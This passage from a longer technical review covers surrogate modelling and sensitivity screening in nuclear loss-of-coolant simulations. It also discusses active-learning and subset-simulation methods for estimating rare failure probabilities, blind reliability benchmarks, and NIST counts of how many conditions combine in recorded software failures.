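They also ran a target version of the test, in which the output is whether the temperature exceeds the threshold. A weighting function can soften the threshold so that runs just below it still contribute some information. In Marrel's results for the first set of runs, at a 10% cutoff, the ordinary test selected 18 inputs and the target test 19, with 14 on both lists, for a total of 23 different inputs. The pump stopping time ranked first on both lists. Five inputs passed only the target test, so screening on temperature alone would have discarded them. Two others, the core's residual power and the law for how pumps lose performance in a mixture of water and steam, mattered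 much more for crossing the threshold than for the temperature in general.

Some of these inputs were probably selected by chance, since a 10% cutoff lets through about one idle input in ten. If the ordinary test caught every influential input, about nine of its 18 selections would be idle. The lenient cutoff still makes sense for safety work, because leaving out an influential input can hide a hazard, while including an idle one makes the surrogate a little harder to fit.

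In the final version of the method, the team tightened the cutoff to 5%, combined the two tests, and divided the inputs into three groups. The first contains the inputs with clear influence, plus any scenario inputs that failed the tests, because the study is about the scenario inputs. The second contains inputs with much weaker influence. The third contains the rest, and the surrogate model treats their combined effect as noise.

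### How the Gaussian process works

The surrogate is a Gaussian process. It starts from an average output μ, a variance σ², and a covariance function that sets how similar the outputs at two points are expected to be. The covariance falls as the points move apart, at a rate that can differ between inputs. If the output changes quickly with break size, for example, a run at one break size is little help in predicting the output at a different one.

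After the runs, the prediction at a new point *x* and the variance of its error are

*ŷ*(*x*) = μ + *k*(*x*)<sup>T</sup> *K*<sup>−1</sup> (*y* − μ)

*s*²(*x*) = σ² − *k*(*x*)<sup>T</sup> *K*<sup>−1</sup> *k*(*x*)

Here *y* is the list of observed temperatures, *K* is the table of covariances between the runs, and *k*(*x*) is the list of covariances between the new point and each run.

To illustrate the formulas with invented numbers, suppose the average is 550 °C with a standard deviation of 80 °C, and a single run reached 650 °C. At a nearby point with a correlation of 0.9, the model predicts 550 + 0.9 × 100 = 640 °C, with a standard deviation of 80 × √(1 − 0.81) ≈ 35 °C. At a distant point with a correlation of 0.1, it predicts 560 °C, with a standard deviation of almost 80 °C.

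Far from every run, then, the prediction returns to the average and the error estimate to its starting value, whatever the reactor does there. If the temperature jumped to 1,500 °C in a region with no runs nearby, the model would still predict about 550 °C, plus or minus 80.

A basic Gaussian process passes exactly through every run, which would be wrong here because two runs with the same selected inputs can still give different outputs if their neglected inputs differ. The team therefore added a noise term, called a nugget, to the diagonal of *K*. With a noise standard deviation of 30 in the example, part of the 100-degree excess is treated as noise, and the prediction at the nearby point drops from 640 °C to 629 °C.

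The difficult part is estimating how quickly the covariance falls for each input. When the team tried to fit all 97 inputs at once, the optimization often failed and the surrogate predicted poorly. So they added the first group one input at a time in order of rank, starting each optimization from the previous result. They added the second group last, using a single rate for all its inputs.

### Checking the surrogate

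With no spare runs for a separate test, the team used cross-validation. They divided the runs into ten parts, fitted the model to nine of them, predicted the tenth, and repeated this until they had a prediction for every run. The predictivity coefficient compares the errors with the overall spread of the temperatures:

*Q*² = 1 − Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² / Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²

A perfect surrogate scores 1, and one that always predicts the average scores 0. The Gaussian process scored about 0.8 on both sets, so it explained about 80% of the variance. Support vector machines, regression trees and a form of linear regression all scored below 0.5. One model that adds up smooth curves scored about 0.7, but only on the second set.

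The model's error estimates were also reasonably accurate. On average, the squared errors differed from the predicted variances by about 15% in the first set and 2% in the second. Some of the model's intervals were wider than necessary.

The surrogate classified 94% of the critical configurations correctly in the first set and 93% in the second. These figures may be less impressive than they sound, because only 10% of runs exceed the threshold. If the rates cover all runs, a rule that always predicted "below" would score 90%. By a rough estimate that assumes normally distributed temperatures and errors, a surrogate with a *Q*² of 0.82, the first set's score in an early version of the study, would classify 94% of all runs correctly but catch only about 60% of the exceedances. A reviewer should therefore not use the surrogate's predictions as a pass-or-fail test for individual cases.

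### The worst combination of break size and pump timing

The last step avoids this problem by using the error estimate along with the prediction. For a given break size and pump stopping time, the chance of exceeding the threshold *q* is

*P* = E[1 − Φ((*q* − *ŷ*) / *s*)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and the average runs over the other inputs. In the noise-free example above, a prediction of 640 °C with a standard deviation of 35 contributes a 17% chance of exceeding 673 °C. A method that looked only at the prediction would count it as zero. Marrel and colleagues used 20,000 random draws for each probability, which would take more than two years per point on the simulator itself.

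In the first set, the break size and the stopping time interact strongly. Each break size has one worst stopping time, which gets steadily earlier as the break gets larger. The overall worst case is a break of 3.57 inches with the pumps stopping at about 908 seconds. The estimated chance of exceeding the threshold in that case is 0.55, compared with 0.10 across all runs.

Physicists could explain this afterward. The temperature depends on how much water the reactor loses, and with a smaller break the pumps must run longer for the reactor to lose the same amount. Below 3.3 inches, the accident develops slowly enough for the protection systems to contain it. Above about 3.9 inches, the break itself has the main effect and the pump timing matters less.

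Of the ten scenario inputs in the second set, only two had much effect on the probability of exceeding the threshold. One was the heat content of the water in the emergency tanks, which shifted the probability by about 0.03 either way. The other was the burn-up, a measure of how much energy the fuel has already produced. The probability fell from 0.175 for the freshest fuel to zero for the most depleted, but not steadily. It rose almost to 0.175 again near the middle of the range, then fell and rose to a smaller peak before the final drop. The final drop occurs because depleted fuel produces less residual heat, while the earlier rises and falls come from changes in fuel temperature over the life of the rod. Physicists knew of these effects, but nobody could see them in plots of the raw data.

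A hazard analyst can use these results because they are stated as values of named physical quantities. A HAZOP team considering "pumps stop later than intended" can see which stopping times are dangerous for each break size, then ask what makes the pumps stop and whether operators could stop them sooner. In a fault tree, the two conditions belong under an AND gate, but the dangerous range of stopping times changes with the break size. The worst region lies in the middle of both ranges, so a team that tried only the extremes of each could have missed it.

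The 0.55 figure is still only the surrogate's estimate, because the team could not run the simulator again to confirm it. Testing it would require about a hundred runs at the worst setting, with the other inputs drawn at random. The runs would take four or five days and, if the estimate is right, should produce between 45 and 65 exceedances.

The team tested the method on a formula with 20 inputs, for which they could calculate the true probabilities. With 200 runs, the surrogate reached a *Q*² of 0.78 and closely reproduced the probability curves for the five inputs of interest. A surrogate that leaves about a fifth of the variance unexplained can therefore still locate dangerous ranges, at least when the function is smooth and one run in ten exceeds the threshold. On the second reactor set, the surrogate's average probability of exceedance was 0.118, while the true share set by the threshold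 was 0.10, so the surrogate overestimated the risk.

### A threshold that one run in ten exceeds

*Integrated Safety Margin Quantification* (Yu, Zhang and Labeau, 2026) gives 1,200 °C as the usual limit for cladding in this kind of accident, so a temperature of 673 °C is not a failure. Marrel's plots of the simulated temperatures end at 800 °C, so the ICSCREAM study maps the hottest tenth of a set of accidents that all stay well within the limit. The same combination of inputs may also be the worst one near 1,200 °C, but other physics can become dominant at higher temperatures. For instance, hot zirconium cladding reacts with steam and releases more heat.

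The choice of threshold also made the statistics much easier, because the first set contains about 89 critical runs. A failure as rare as the invented three-way one would have produced about one. Raguet and Marrel say low failure probabilities are a difficulty for every form of target sensitivity analysis, and Marrel and colleagues say they still need to study how the results change with the threshold.

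Yu and colleagues searched for an extreme case by simulating a break of 3 to 8 inches with 46 uncertain inputs. They used a limit of 600 °C because their model divides the core too coarsely to capture local hot spots. They fitted a random forest, a surrogate that averages many decision trees, to 59 runs. They read off the worst value of each of five inputs separately, then ran the simulator with all five at those values. The temperature passed 1,000 °C, the most the simulation could handle.

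They ran the simulator at the end, so their worst case does not rest on the surrogate alone. But a search that varies one input at a time and averages over the others cannot show that the worst stopping time depends on the break size. The two studies also disagree about small breaks. Yu and colleagues found that the smallest break, 3 inches, was the worst, while breaks below 3.3 inches were mild in the ICSCREAM study. This is probably because Yu and colleagues assumed that only the low-pressure pumps could inject water, and a small break leaves the pressure too high for those pumps. A worst case therefore depends on which safety systems the analysts assume are working.

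### The unexplained fifth of the variance

The surrogate leaves 20% of the variance unexplained, which could come from the neglected inputs, errors in the fit, or irregular behavior of the simulator itself. Marrel and colleagues added the neglected inputs back one by one, but the predictions did not improve, so they concluded that the simulator was partly responsible. Small changes in its inputs can switch the simulated flow from one pattern to another and make the temperature jump.

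This test is suggestive but not decisive, because a Gaussian process gets harder to fit with every added input and may fail to use the information in that input. If the explanation is right, a smooth surrogate with the same noise everywhere is a problem for hazard analysis, because it averages away the sudden jumps that analysts most want to find. Marrel and colleagues suggest models that split the input space into regions and fit each one separately.

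### Influential inputs that screening can miss

Marrel and colleagues warn that an input can have little influence overall but strongly affect how dangerous a scenario input is. With too few runs, the HSIC tests would discard such an input, and the estimated probabilities for the scenario input would then be wrong. Cross-validation might not reveal the mistake, because omitting the input adds little to the average error.

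The tests can detect some interactions. In the team's 20-input formula, one input has no effect of its own on the average output but accounts for about 30% of the variance through its interaction with another. The HSIC test selected this input using 200 runs, because the input changes the spread of the outputs.

More runs would not help the screening detect the parity failure described earlier, which occurs when an odd number of its three inputs are above 0.5. This failure is statistically independent of each input taken alone, so each input's HSIC is exactly zero and the screening would discard all three.

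Sarazin (2024), in *Towards more interpretable kernel-based sensitivity analysis*, examined a total-order version of HSIC as a remedy, with Marrel, Chabridon and others. Sarazin compared it with the ordinary test on a standard three-input function, using samples of only 50 runs. The ordinary test had a statistical power of 0.88 for the first input but only 0.07 and 0.22 for the other two, although both affect the output. After Sarazin added a strong interaction between the first two inputs, the ordinary test had a power of 0.59 and 0.63 for them, compared with 0.92 and 0.94 for the total-order test. Both tests still missed the third input almost every time.

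In *Application of HSIC-ANOVA indices to an industrial thermal-hydraulic case*, Chabridon, Ajenjo and colleagues (2024) tried the total-order indices on 1,496 CATHARE2 runs with about 100 inputs. They see great potential for detecting fine interactions, but say they still need to understand the patterns the indices detect. The indices also assume independent inputs, but in the ICSCREAM data the range of pump stopping times depends on the break size.

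*A new kernel-based approach for the global sensitivity analysis of models* (2026) extends first-order and total HSIC indices to correlated inputs. *Kernel Tuning for the HSIC-Based Global Sensitivity Analysis of High-Dimensional Models* (2026) deals with anomalies that appear when analysts calculate HSIC indices for models with many inputs. It uses 5,000 samples, more than five times as many as the first reactor set.

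In September 2026, Marrel and Iooss, two of the ICSCREAM authors, reported in *Active subspace embedding for parsimonious gaussian process surrogates* that screening can also damage a surrogate's error estimates. They used a simpler version of the accident, with 27 inputs, in a test facility at 1/48 of the reactor's scale. They fitted three surrogates to 700 runs and tested them on 300 others, which is a cleaner check than cross-validation. The table gives the average gap between the stated coverage of the prediction intervals and the share of test runs that fell inside them.

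| Surrogate | Dimensions | *Q*² | Average coverage gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All inputs | 27 | 0.936 | 6.2 points |
| Inputs that passed HSIC screening | 10 | 0.929 | 8.7 points |
| Active subspace | 6 | 0.934 | 4.7 points |

Screening out 17 inputs hardly changed the predictions but made the intervals less reliable, which matters for ICSCREAM because its exceedance probabilities depend on them. For the third surrogate, Marrel and Iooss screen only lightly, down to 20 inputs, and then look for the active subspace, the few weighted sums of inputs along which the temperature changes most. To find these sums, they fit a first Gaussian process, calculate how steeply it rises or falls with each input at many points, and extract the dominant directions.

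Six such directions gave the best intervals, but they are harder to use in a hazard analysis because each can combine as many as 20 physical quantities. A HAZOP team can discuss a longer pump delay, but it would have trouble discussing a rise in a weighted sum of friction, pressure and break size. The team would first have to translate the results back into the original inputs.

### Inputs that experts had already named

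The reactor studies began with a great deal of knowledge. Engineers had already chosen about a hundred quantities that could matter and given ranges or distributions for all of them, some based on experiments with scale models of a reactor. Yu and colleagues chose their 46 inputs from earlier rankings of the phenomena in such accidents, the plant's safety reports, and experience with the simulator. The engineers had also reduced the history of the accident to single numbers, such as the time at which the pumps stop, so the statisticians did not have to model how the design's behavior depends on its past inputs.

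Reviewers of an opaque design may have no comparable list. For one component of Chenna's chips, screening the 1,076 or so pixels at a 5% cutoff would let through about 54 idle ones by chance. If a surrogate then showed that two pixels interact, the reviewers could confirm it with more simulations, but they would have no explanation like the physicists' account of water loss from which to predict whether the pixels would also interact under other conditions.

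## Blind tests of surrogate methods on hidden functions

Engineers knew a great deal about the reactor before the ICSCREAM study began, but nobody had a correct answer to check the study's estimates against. In a blind test, the organizers hide a function whose failure probability they have already computed, and participants estimate that probability using only the inputs they submit and the outputs they receive. Participants are in much the same position as reviewers of an opaque design, except that they eventually learn how far off their estimates were.

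### Active learning

The reactor team could use only the runs it already had. In active learning, the analyst uses the surrogate model to choose each new run, picking the one expected to reveal the most about the failure boundary. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, found that most published methods are variations on two originals. One is AK-MCS, which Echard and colleagues introduced in 2011. The letters stand for active Kriging (Kriging is another name for fitting a Gaussian process) and Monte Carlo simulation (random sampling).

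The method uses the margin *g*(*x*) = *c* − *f*(*x*), where *c* is the failure limit and *f*(*x*) is the output. The design fails where *g* is zero or negative.

1. Draw a large set of random candidate points, say 100,000, from the input distribution, without running the design at any of them.
2. Run the design at about ten points spread over the input space.
3. Fit a Gaussian process to the runs, and use it to predict the margin *μ*(*x*) and its standard deviation *s*(*x*) at every candidate. The share of candidates with a negative predicted margin is the current estimate of the failure probability.
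4. Calculate *U*(*x*) = |*μ*(*x*)| / *s*(*x*) for every candidate.
5. Stop if *U* is above 2 everywhere. Otherwise, run the design at the candidate with the lowest *U* and go back to step 3.

*U* is the number of standard deviations between the predicted margin and zero, so the chance that the surrogate puts a point on the wrong side of the boundary is Φ(−*U*). With a predicted margin of 10 °C and a standard deviation of 20 °C, *U* is 0.5 and the chance is 31%. With a margin of 60 °C and the same standard deviation, *U* is 3 and the chance is 0.1%. The next run goes to the more doubtful point, so most runs end up near the boundary. The surrogate can remain inaccurate elsewhere without affecting the estimate.

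The stopping value of 2 allows a 2.3% chance of error at the most doubtful candidate. Moustapha and colleagues call this rule extremely conservative because it leads to unnecessary runs. Other rules stop when the estimated probability stabilizes, which saves runs but can end the search too early.

The candidate set is a weak point when failures are rare, because it may not contain any. If the failure probability is one in a million, 100,000 candidates have only about a 10% chance of including a failure.

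### Subset simulation

Subset simulation, which Au and Beck introduced in 2001, reaches a rare failure through a series of more common events. It splits a one-in-a-million event into six steps, each with a probability of about one in ten. *Branching Subset Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2022) describes the procedure in detail.

The analyst runs the design at, say, 1,000 random points and keeps the 100 with the smallest margins. The largest margin among these becomes the first threshold. Each of the 100 points then starts a chain of ten points. To extend a chain, the analyst takes a random step from its last point, favoring more likely inputs, and rejects the step if the margin rises above the threshold. This gives 1,000 points with margins at or below the threshold. The analyst again keeps the 100 with the smallest margins, sets a lower threshold, and repeats until at least a tenth of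 the points are failures.

The failure probability is the product of the steps:

*P*(*F*) = *P*(*F*<sub>1</sub>) × *P*(*F*<sub>2</sub>|*F*<sub>1</sub>) × … × *P*(*F*|*F*<sub>m</sub>)

where *F*<sub>1</sub> to *F*<sub>m</sub> are the regions inside the successive thresholds. With five thresholds and a final share of 10%, the estimate is 0.1<sup>6</sup>, or one in a million. It takes 5,500 runs, while plain random sampling would produce one failure per million runs on average.

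The two methods work well together. An analyst can run subset simulation on the surrogate, where each run takes almost no time, and use the points it generates as candidates for the next real run.

### The 2019 Black-box Reliability Challenge

The Dutch research organization TNO ran a contest for such methods, the Black-box Reliability Challenge, from March to December 2019. The organizers object in its *Introduction* that earlier comparisons let analysts explore the test problems to an unrealistic degree. They kept their own functions on a server, and participants could only submit inputs and receive outputs.

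The Black-box Reliability Challenge's *Challenge problems* lists 27 functions, 16 with a single failure criterion and 11 in a set for multiple criteria. Participants knew the probability distribution of every input and could query each function up to 10,000 times. For the set of 11, they received the value of each criterion and of the whole system, but not the rule that combined them.

TNO later released the formulas and answers for the Black-box Reliability Challenge in *Reliability problems*. The functions have between 2 and 225 inputs, and their failure probabilities range from 0.36 down to about 1.5 in ten million. For ten of the 27 functions, a participant who used all 10,000 queries on random points should have expected to find less than one failure.

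Nine research groups entered the Black-box Reliability Challenge, and TNO plotted their anonymous answers against the reference solutions in the challenge's *Results*. Moustapha and colleagues write that their own entry, which combined a type of Gaussian process with subset simulation and chose its runs by *U*, was both the most accurate and the most efficient on 24 of the 27 functions. This is good evidence that the approach works better than its rivals on functions nobody has tuned it to, but the ranking does not show how large its errors were.

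The tests have reference solutions, which reviewers of an opaque design lack, but some of these solutions look wrong. For one function with two inputs, TNO gives a failure probability of 0.00018, while Moustapha and colleagues list 0.0032. Numerical integration of the published formula gives 0.0032. For another function, with five inputs, TNO gives 0.0075 and Moustapha and colleagues give 0.00077, and integration again supports the latter. Unless the mistake is in the printed formulas, a participant with the right answer would have appeared wrong by a factor of about 10 or more.

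### 39 strategies on 20 functions

Moustapha and colleagues also ran a larger comparison, using 20 functions with 2 to 100 inputs. They took 11 from the TNO set and most of the others from the literature. They built 39 strategies by combining different surrogates, ways of estimating the probability, rules for choosing the next run, and stopping rules. They repeated nearly every analysis 15 times and added two methods that use no surrogate, which gave about 12,300 solutions in all. Each strategy started with a small set of runs and could then add at most 100 plus ten per input.

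No strategy was best on every function. The most reliable combination used subset simulation, *U*, and a surrogate called PC-Kriging, which fits a polynomial to the overall trend and a Gaussian process to what remains. Ordinary Gaussian processes did noticeably worse with 20 or more inputs. Nearly every method became less accurate when failures were rarer than about 2 in 10,000.

As expected, the methods without a surrogate used the most runs. More than half of the surrogate strategies were also more accurate than those methods. Because a surrogate is fast, the team could use 100,000 points at each level of subset simulation, compared with 1,000 when running the function directly.

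For most functions, the typical error in the reliability index β was below 1%. Engineers often use β in place of the failure probability *P*, where *P* = Φ(−β). Because β changes slowly when *P* is small, a small percentage error in β can mean a large one in *P*. One TNO function has four separate failure regions of equal size, with a total probability of 7.65 in ten million and a β of 4.81. A strategy that found only two of the regions would halve the estimated probability but raise β only to about 4.95, an error of less than 3%. When Moustapha and colleagues ranked strategies by the number of runs, they accepted any answer within 5%. A hazard analyst could not accept this one, because it misses two of the four ways the design fails.

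The four-region function was among the hardest in the benchmark. Random sampling rarely produces a failure there, and the team's version of importance sampling concentrates its runs around the single most likely failure point. Both methods also failed on this function when the team ran them without a surrogate. Moustapha and colleagues conclude that the surrogates were never the main reason a strategy failed, and that an active learning strategy inherits the weaknesses of its sampling method. This may not hold for other kinds of problems, because all but two of the test functions are formulas and the team excluded problems with hundreds of inputs, such as a chip with a thousand pixels.

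### How a search misses a second failure region

In *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation*, Breitung (2017) constructed functions on which subset simulation goes wrong. One of them, which TNO later included in its challenge, has two normally distributed inputs and fails if *X*<sub>1</sub> exceeds 4 or *X*<sub>2</sub> exceeds 5. The probabilities of these events are 32 in a million and 0.29 in a million, so *X*<sub>1</sub> causes 99% of the failures.

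Under ordinary conditions, however, raising *X*<sub>2</sub> reduces the margin ten times as fast as raising *X*<sub>1</sub>. The effect of *X*<sub>1</sub> becomes steep only when *X*<sub>1</sub> exceeds 3.5. Subset simulation keeps the points with the smallest margins, so it tends to move toward higher values of *X*<sub>2</sub> and discard the points that would have led to the main failure region.

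Kinnear and DiazDelaO ran subset simulation on this function 100 times, with 500 points per level, and it missed the main region in 77 runs. The 100 estimates averaged 2.4 in 100,000, which is fairly close to the true value, but hardly any single estimate was close. If the 77 runs gave about 3 in 10 million each, the other 23 must have averaged about 1 in 10,000, which is three times too high. A reviewer who ran the method once would probably report a failure probability about a hundred times too low and draw only the minor branch of the fault tree.

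Each search has a 77% chance of missing the region, so repeating it 12 times independently would find the region at least once with 95% confidence. But the reviewer would have to know that 12 searches were needed, and Breitung's main complaint is that the results of subset simulation don't show when the search has gone wrong.

Another of Breitung's examples has two versions with the same failure region but different margins for the safe inputs. On one version, subset simulation gives roughly the correct probability of 3.2 in 100,000. On the other, its sample points move toward the wrong region and the estimate is 2.9 in ten million. Reviewers of an opaque design can often choose among several outputs, such as a temperature or an error signal, and this choice alone could determine which failure they find.

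Breitung also tested a function with four equal failure regions, like the one in the benchmark. In 50 runs, subset simulation found all four regions 9 times, three regions 29 times, two regions 11 times and one region once. Breitung expected the missed regions to make the probability estimates too low. *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (2026) disputes this for a nearly identical function, on the grounds that the regions are equally important.

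The newer argument seems right about the probability. The method multiplies the shares of points that pass each threshold, and if the regions are identical, these shares are the same whether the points occupy two regions or four. The estimate can therefore be correct even when the search misses half the failure regions. This is still a serious omission for a hazard analysis, because the four regions correspond to the four combinations of high and low inputs, and a HAZOP team would need to consider each one separately.

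### Why the surrogate gives no warning

A Gaussian process estimates its own error. This estimate is high in an unprobed region, but often not high enough to trigger a run there, because it is fitted to the runs so far and relies on the assumption that the output varies about as much in untested places as in tested ones.

Suppose a team has found one failure region and mapped its edge. The fitted model has an average margin of 100 °C across the input space, with a standard deviation of 40 °C. Far from every run, its prediction and error equal these two values, so *U* is 100 / 40 = 2.5, which is above the stopping value of 2. AK-MCS would stop without testing the unprobed region, and would put the chance of failure at any point there at 0.6%, even if the design always failed in part of it.

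The 0.6% chance of error in AK-MCS is small, but it is valid only if the model is right, and the runs cannot show whether the model is right in regions without runs. Cross-validation has the same limitation because it tests the surrogate only at points that already have runs.

If the candidate set contains no points from the second region, the method never calculates *U* there. Generating candidates with subset simulation helps with rare failures, but the surrogate then guides the search, so the chains will move away from the second region if the surrogate predicts a large safety margin there.

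### Searching for separate regions

The most direct remedy is to stop the search from concentrating on one region. Kinnear and DiazDelaO's branching method divides the input space during the search and continues subset simulation separately in each part, so it keeps searching parts with moderately small margins even when another part looks more promising. The 2026 directional method uses several local thresholds, four or eight in its tests, but estimating each one takes additional runs.

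*Niching Importance Sampling for Multi-modal Rare-event Simulation* (Kinnear and DiazDelaO, 2026) borrows a technique from evolutionary search. Its program runs one chain at a time and records where each ends. To check whether a new point lies in an explored region, it evaluates the function halfway between that point and a recorded endpoint. If the halfway point is safer than both, the program treats them as belonging to separate regions. Later chains must stay out of the explored regions. The program also adds increasing amounts of random noise to the starting points, which helps it search beyond the ordinary range of inputs.

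The program found both failure regions of Breitung's two-input function. It also found all four regions of a harder function, in which the margin rises again between ordinary conditions and the likeliest failure. Subset simulation is very unlikely to cross such a safe zone, so repeating it would help little. The halfway test is only a rough guide, because if the safe zone between two regions does not include the halfway point, the program can mistake them for one region and never explore the second.

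System-level active learning models each failure criterion separately. If a design can fail by overheating or by losing signal, a single surrogate for the worse of the two margins has to fit a sharp bend where the worse margin switches from one to the other. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning and global sensitivity analysis* (Moustapha, Parisi and colleagues, 2023) instead fits one surrogate to each margin. Its program groups the most uncertain points into clusters and picks a new run from each, so that it samples several failure regions at once. It then uses Sobol indices to choose which surrogates to update.

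This method works with any combination of AND and OR gates that the analysts can write down. In problems with few inputs, it starts with runs up to five standard deviations from the average, which makes it more likely to reach distant failures. But it cannot create a surrogate for a failure criterion that nobody has thought to measure. It stops when β changes by less than 0.5% three times in a row, but the paper acknowledges that this does not guarantee convergence to the true probability.

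### Adding real runs and conservative bounds

A hybrid estimator uses the surrogate to choose a final set of real runs and then corrects the surrogate's estimate with their results. One example is meta-IS, which Dubourg and colleagues developed in 2012. For each point, the surrogate gives a chance of failure π(*x*) = Φ(−*μ*(*x*)/*s*(*x*)). The analyst draws points in proportion to π(*x*) times their ordinary probability density, runs the real design at each, and calculates

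*P*(*F*) = E[π(*X*)] × average of (1/π(*x*) for each failure, 0 for each safe run)

The first factor is the surrogate's estimate, and the second corrects it. As long as π is positive everywhere in the failure region, the result is correct on average, even with a poor surrogate.

In practice, the correction depends on whether the real runs reach the missed region. Suppose the known failure region has a probability of 0.001, and unprobed conditions make up 10% of normal use. They contain a second failure region, also with a probability of 0.001, where the surrogate gives a 0.6% chance of failure as before. About one in 260 real runs would land in the second region. With 100 real runs, the chance of finding it is 32%, compared with 10% for random sampling. When a run lands there, it counts as about 160 failures, so the estimate jumps. The analyst should then investigate the point rather than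 dismiss it as an outlier.

A conservative bound counts the surrogate's uncertainty against the design by treating a point as a failure whenever *μ* − 2*s* is negative, not only when the predicted margin *μ* is negative. Moustapha and colleagues stop the search when this bound and the matching optimistic one give nearly the same β.

The bound is useful near a known boundary, but it relies on the same *s*. In the example with an average margin of 100 °C and a standard deviation of 40 °C, the lower bound in the unprobed region is 20 °C, so the point still counts as safe. With a standard deviation of 60 °C, the bound would be −20 °C and every unprobed condition would count as a failure. A small change in the fit can therefore switch a whole region from safe to unsafe.

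A firmer bound needs outside knowledge of how fast the output can change. If the margin at one run is 50 °C and can fall by at most 200 °C per unit of distance, every point within 0.25 of that run is guaranteed to be safe, regardless of any fitted variance. With two inputs scaled from 0 to 1, nine such runs in a three-by-three grid would cover the space. With ten inputs, a ball of that radius fills only 2.4 millionths of the space, so covering it would take more than 400,000 runs. Reviewers of an opaque design would also need a reason to believe the 200 °C limit, which would normally come from understanding the mechanism.

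### The 2025 NASA and DNV challenge

In the TNO challenge and the benchmark, the analyst knew how the inputs vary. In 2025, NASA and DNV, a Norwegian risk management company, set an uncertainty quantification (UQ) challenge in which teams had to work this out as well. NASA's *UQ Challenge announcement* (2024) invited teams to present their solutions at a conference in Stavanger in June 2025.

In DNV's *UQ Challenge 2025*, teams received a compiled simulator that they could run but not read. Two of its inputs vary at random, three have fixed values that the teams did not know, and three are settings that the designer controls. The teams also received sample output from the "real system" at a baseline design, and could then request data from ten designs of their choice, with 100 samples for each. They had to use this data to infer the distribution of the random inputs and a range for each fixed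 input, then find good control settings.

The fixed values remained uncertain, so a cautious team would calculate the failure probability for the worst values in their ranges. One team's worst-case estimate was 0.38 in a million during its optimization, but up to 2.3 in a million, about six times as high, when it checked the design afterward. Some increase is common because the optimizer tends to select designs whose estimated probability is too low by chance. A hazard analysis should therefore use estimates from fresh runs made after the design is final.

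The same team's ranges for the fixed inputs stayed wide because those inputs barely affected the output. Suppose, for example, that an unknown input *E* lies between 0 and 1 and adds 0.01*E* to an output that has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Moving *E* from 0 to 1 shifts the average output by 0.01. With 1,000 samples, the standard error of the average is 0.03, so the data are consistent with every value of *E* and cannot narrow its range. Even telling 0 from 1 with reasonable confidence would take about 40,000 samples.

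More data would not help the team separate two unknown inputs if they affected the output only through their sum. The team could learn the sum precisely and still know little about either input.

A wide range does no harm if the input has no effect on failure either. But samples from ordinary operation mostly show how an input affects ordinary output, and some inputs matter only near the limit, as in the invented three-way failure. Teams can check for this on the simulator by holding the other inputs near the failure boundary and varying the uncertain one across its range. If the failure probability changes, the next experiment on the real system should use control settings that reveal the input's effect. This is a good reason to let teams choose their own ten designs.

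## How many conditions combine in recorded failures, and fault trees learned from them

The more conditions it usually takes to cause a failure, the larger the combinations reviewers have to search. Software researchers have counted these conditions in records of real failures. Their counts suggest the combination size at which testing can stop, and the failing combinations can supply the branches of a fault tree.

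### Counts from failure reports

In 1999, researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began reading descriptions of software failures and counting the conditions that had to hold at the same time for each failure to occur. For example, one medical device failed when its altitude adjustment was 0 meters and its flow was below 2.2 liters per minute, a combination of two conditions.

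The first study used 15 years of medical device recalls. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) reports that only 109 of the 342 software recalls contained enough detail to count the conditions involved. Testing all pairs of settings would have detected 97% of these 109 failures, and the most complex one needed four conditions. NIST then studied bug reports from early releases of the Mozilla browser and the Apache web server, and 329 error reports from a scientific database that NASA was developing. The table shows the cumulative percentage of failures by number of conditions. Its figures come from *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), which also includes a study of network protocols.

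| Conditions | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA database | Network protocols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66 | 29 | 42 | 68 | 17 |
| 2 | 97 | 76 | 70 | 93 | 62 |
| 3 | 99 | 95 | 89 | 98 | 87 |
| 4 | 100 | 97 | 96 | 100 | 98 |
| 5 | | 99 | 96 | | 100 |
| 6 | | 100 | 100 | | |

No failure in the table needed more than six conditions, and NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* gives the same maximum for thousands of failure reports. Under what NIST calls the interaction rule, one or two conditions cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures need three or more.

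The systems still differ a great deal. A single condition was enough to cause 68% of the database failures but only 17% of those in network protocols. In *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement*, Kuhn suggests that testing and use remove the simple faults first. The database had only tens of testers at that stage, while hundreds of millions of people used the network protocols. But simple faults can still reach service. The Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 because of a single condition, a horizontal velocity higher than its predecessor's.

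### Covering arrays

If no failure needs more than *t* conditions, testers can find them all without trying every combination of inputs. They can use a covering array of strength *t*, a set of tests in which every combination of values of every *t* inputs occurs at least once. For three on-off switches, four tests cover all the pairs:

| Test | First switch | Second switch | Third switch |
|---|---|---|---|
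| A | on | on | off |
| B | on | off | on |
| C | off | on | on |
| D | off | off | off |

For any two switches, the tests include both on, both off, and each one on without the other. Each test covers one combination for each of the three pairs, so the four tests cover all 12 combinations. With more switches, the reduction in tests is much larger. Ten switches have 1,024 possible settings, but 13 tests cover every combination of any three switches. In *Combinatorial Methods in Software Testing*, Kuhn (2016) gives the example of 34 switches, which have 17 billion possible settings. Covering every combination of any three takes 33 tests, and covering every combination of any four takes 85.

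An array does not guarantee coverage of interactions above its strength. The four tests in the table would miss a failure that occurs when all three switches are on. They would also miss the parity failure described earlier, because every test has an even number of switches on.

The number of tests grows roughly as *v*<sup>t</sup> log *n*, for *n* inputs with *v* values each and a strength of *t*. Adding inputs therefore adds few tests, while raising the strength by one multiplies the number of tests by about *v*. Kuhn's figures for nine Android phone settings, with three to five values each and 172,800 possible configurations, show this growth.

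| Strength | Tests | Share of all configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 29 | 0.02% |
| 3 | 137 | 0.08% |
| 4 | 625 | 0.4% |
| 5 | 2,532 | 1.5% |
| 6 | 9,168 | 5.3% |

Testers have to divide a continuous input into ranges and assume that the design behaves the same way throughout each range. If they split each input of the invented three-way example into ten equal ranges, a strength-3 array is certain to trigger the failure. The array needs at least 10<sup>3</sup> = 1,000 tests, while 3,000 random runs would find the failure with 95% probability.

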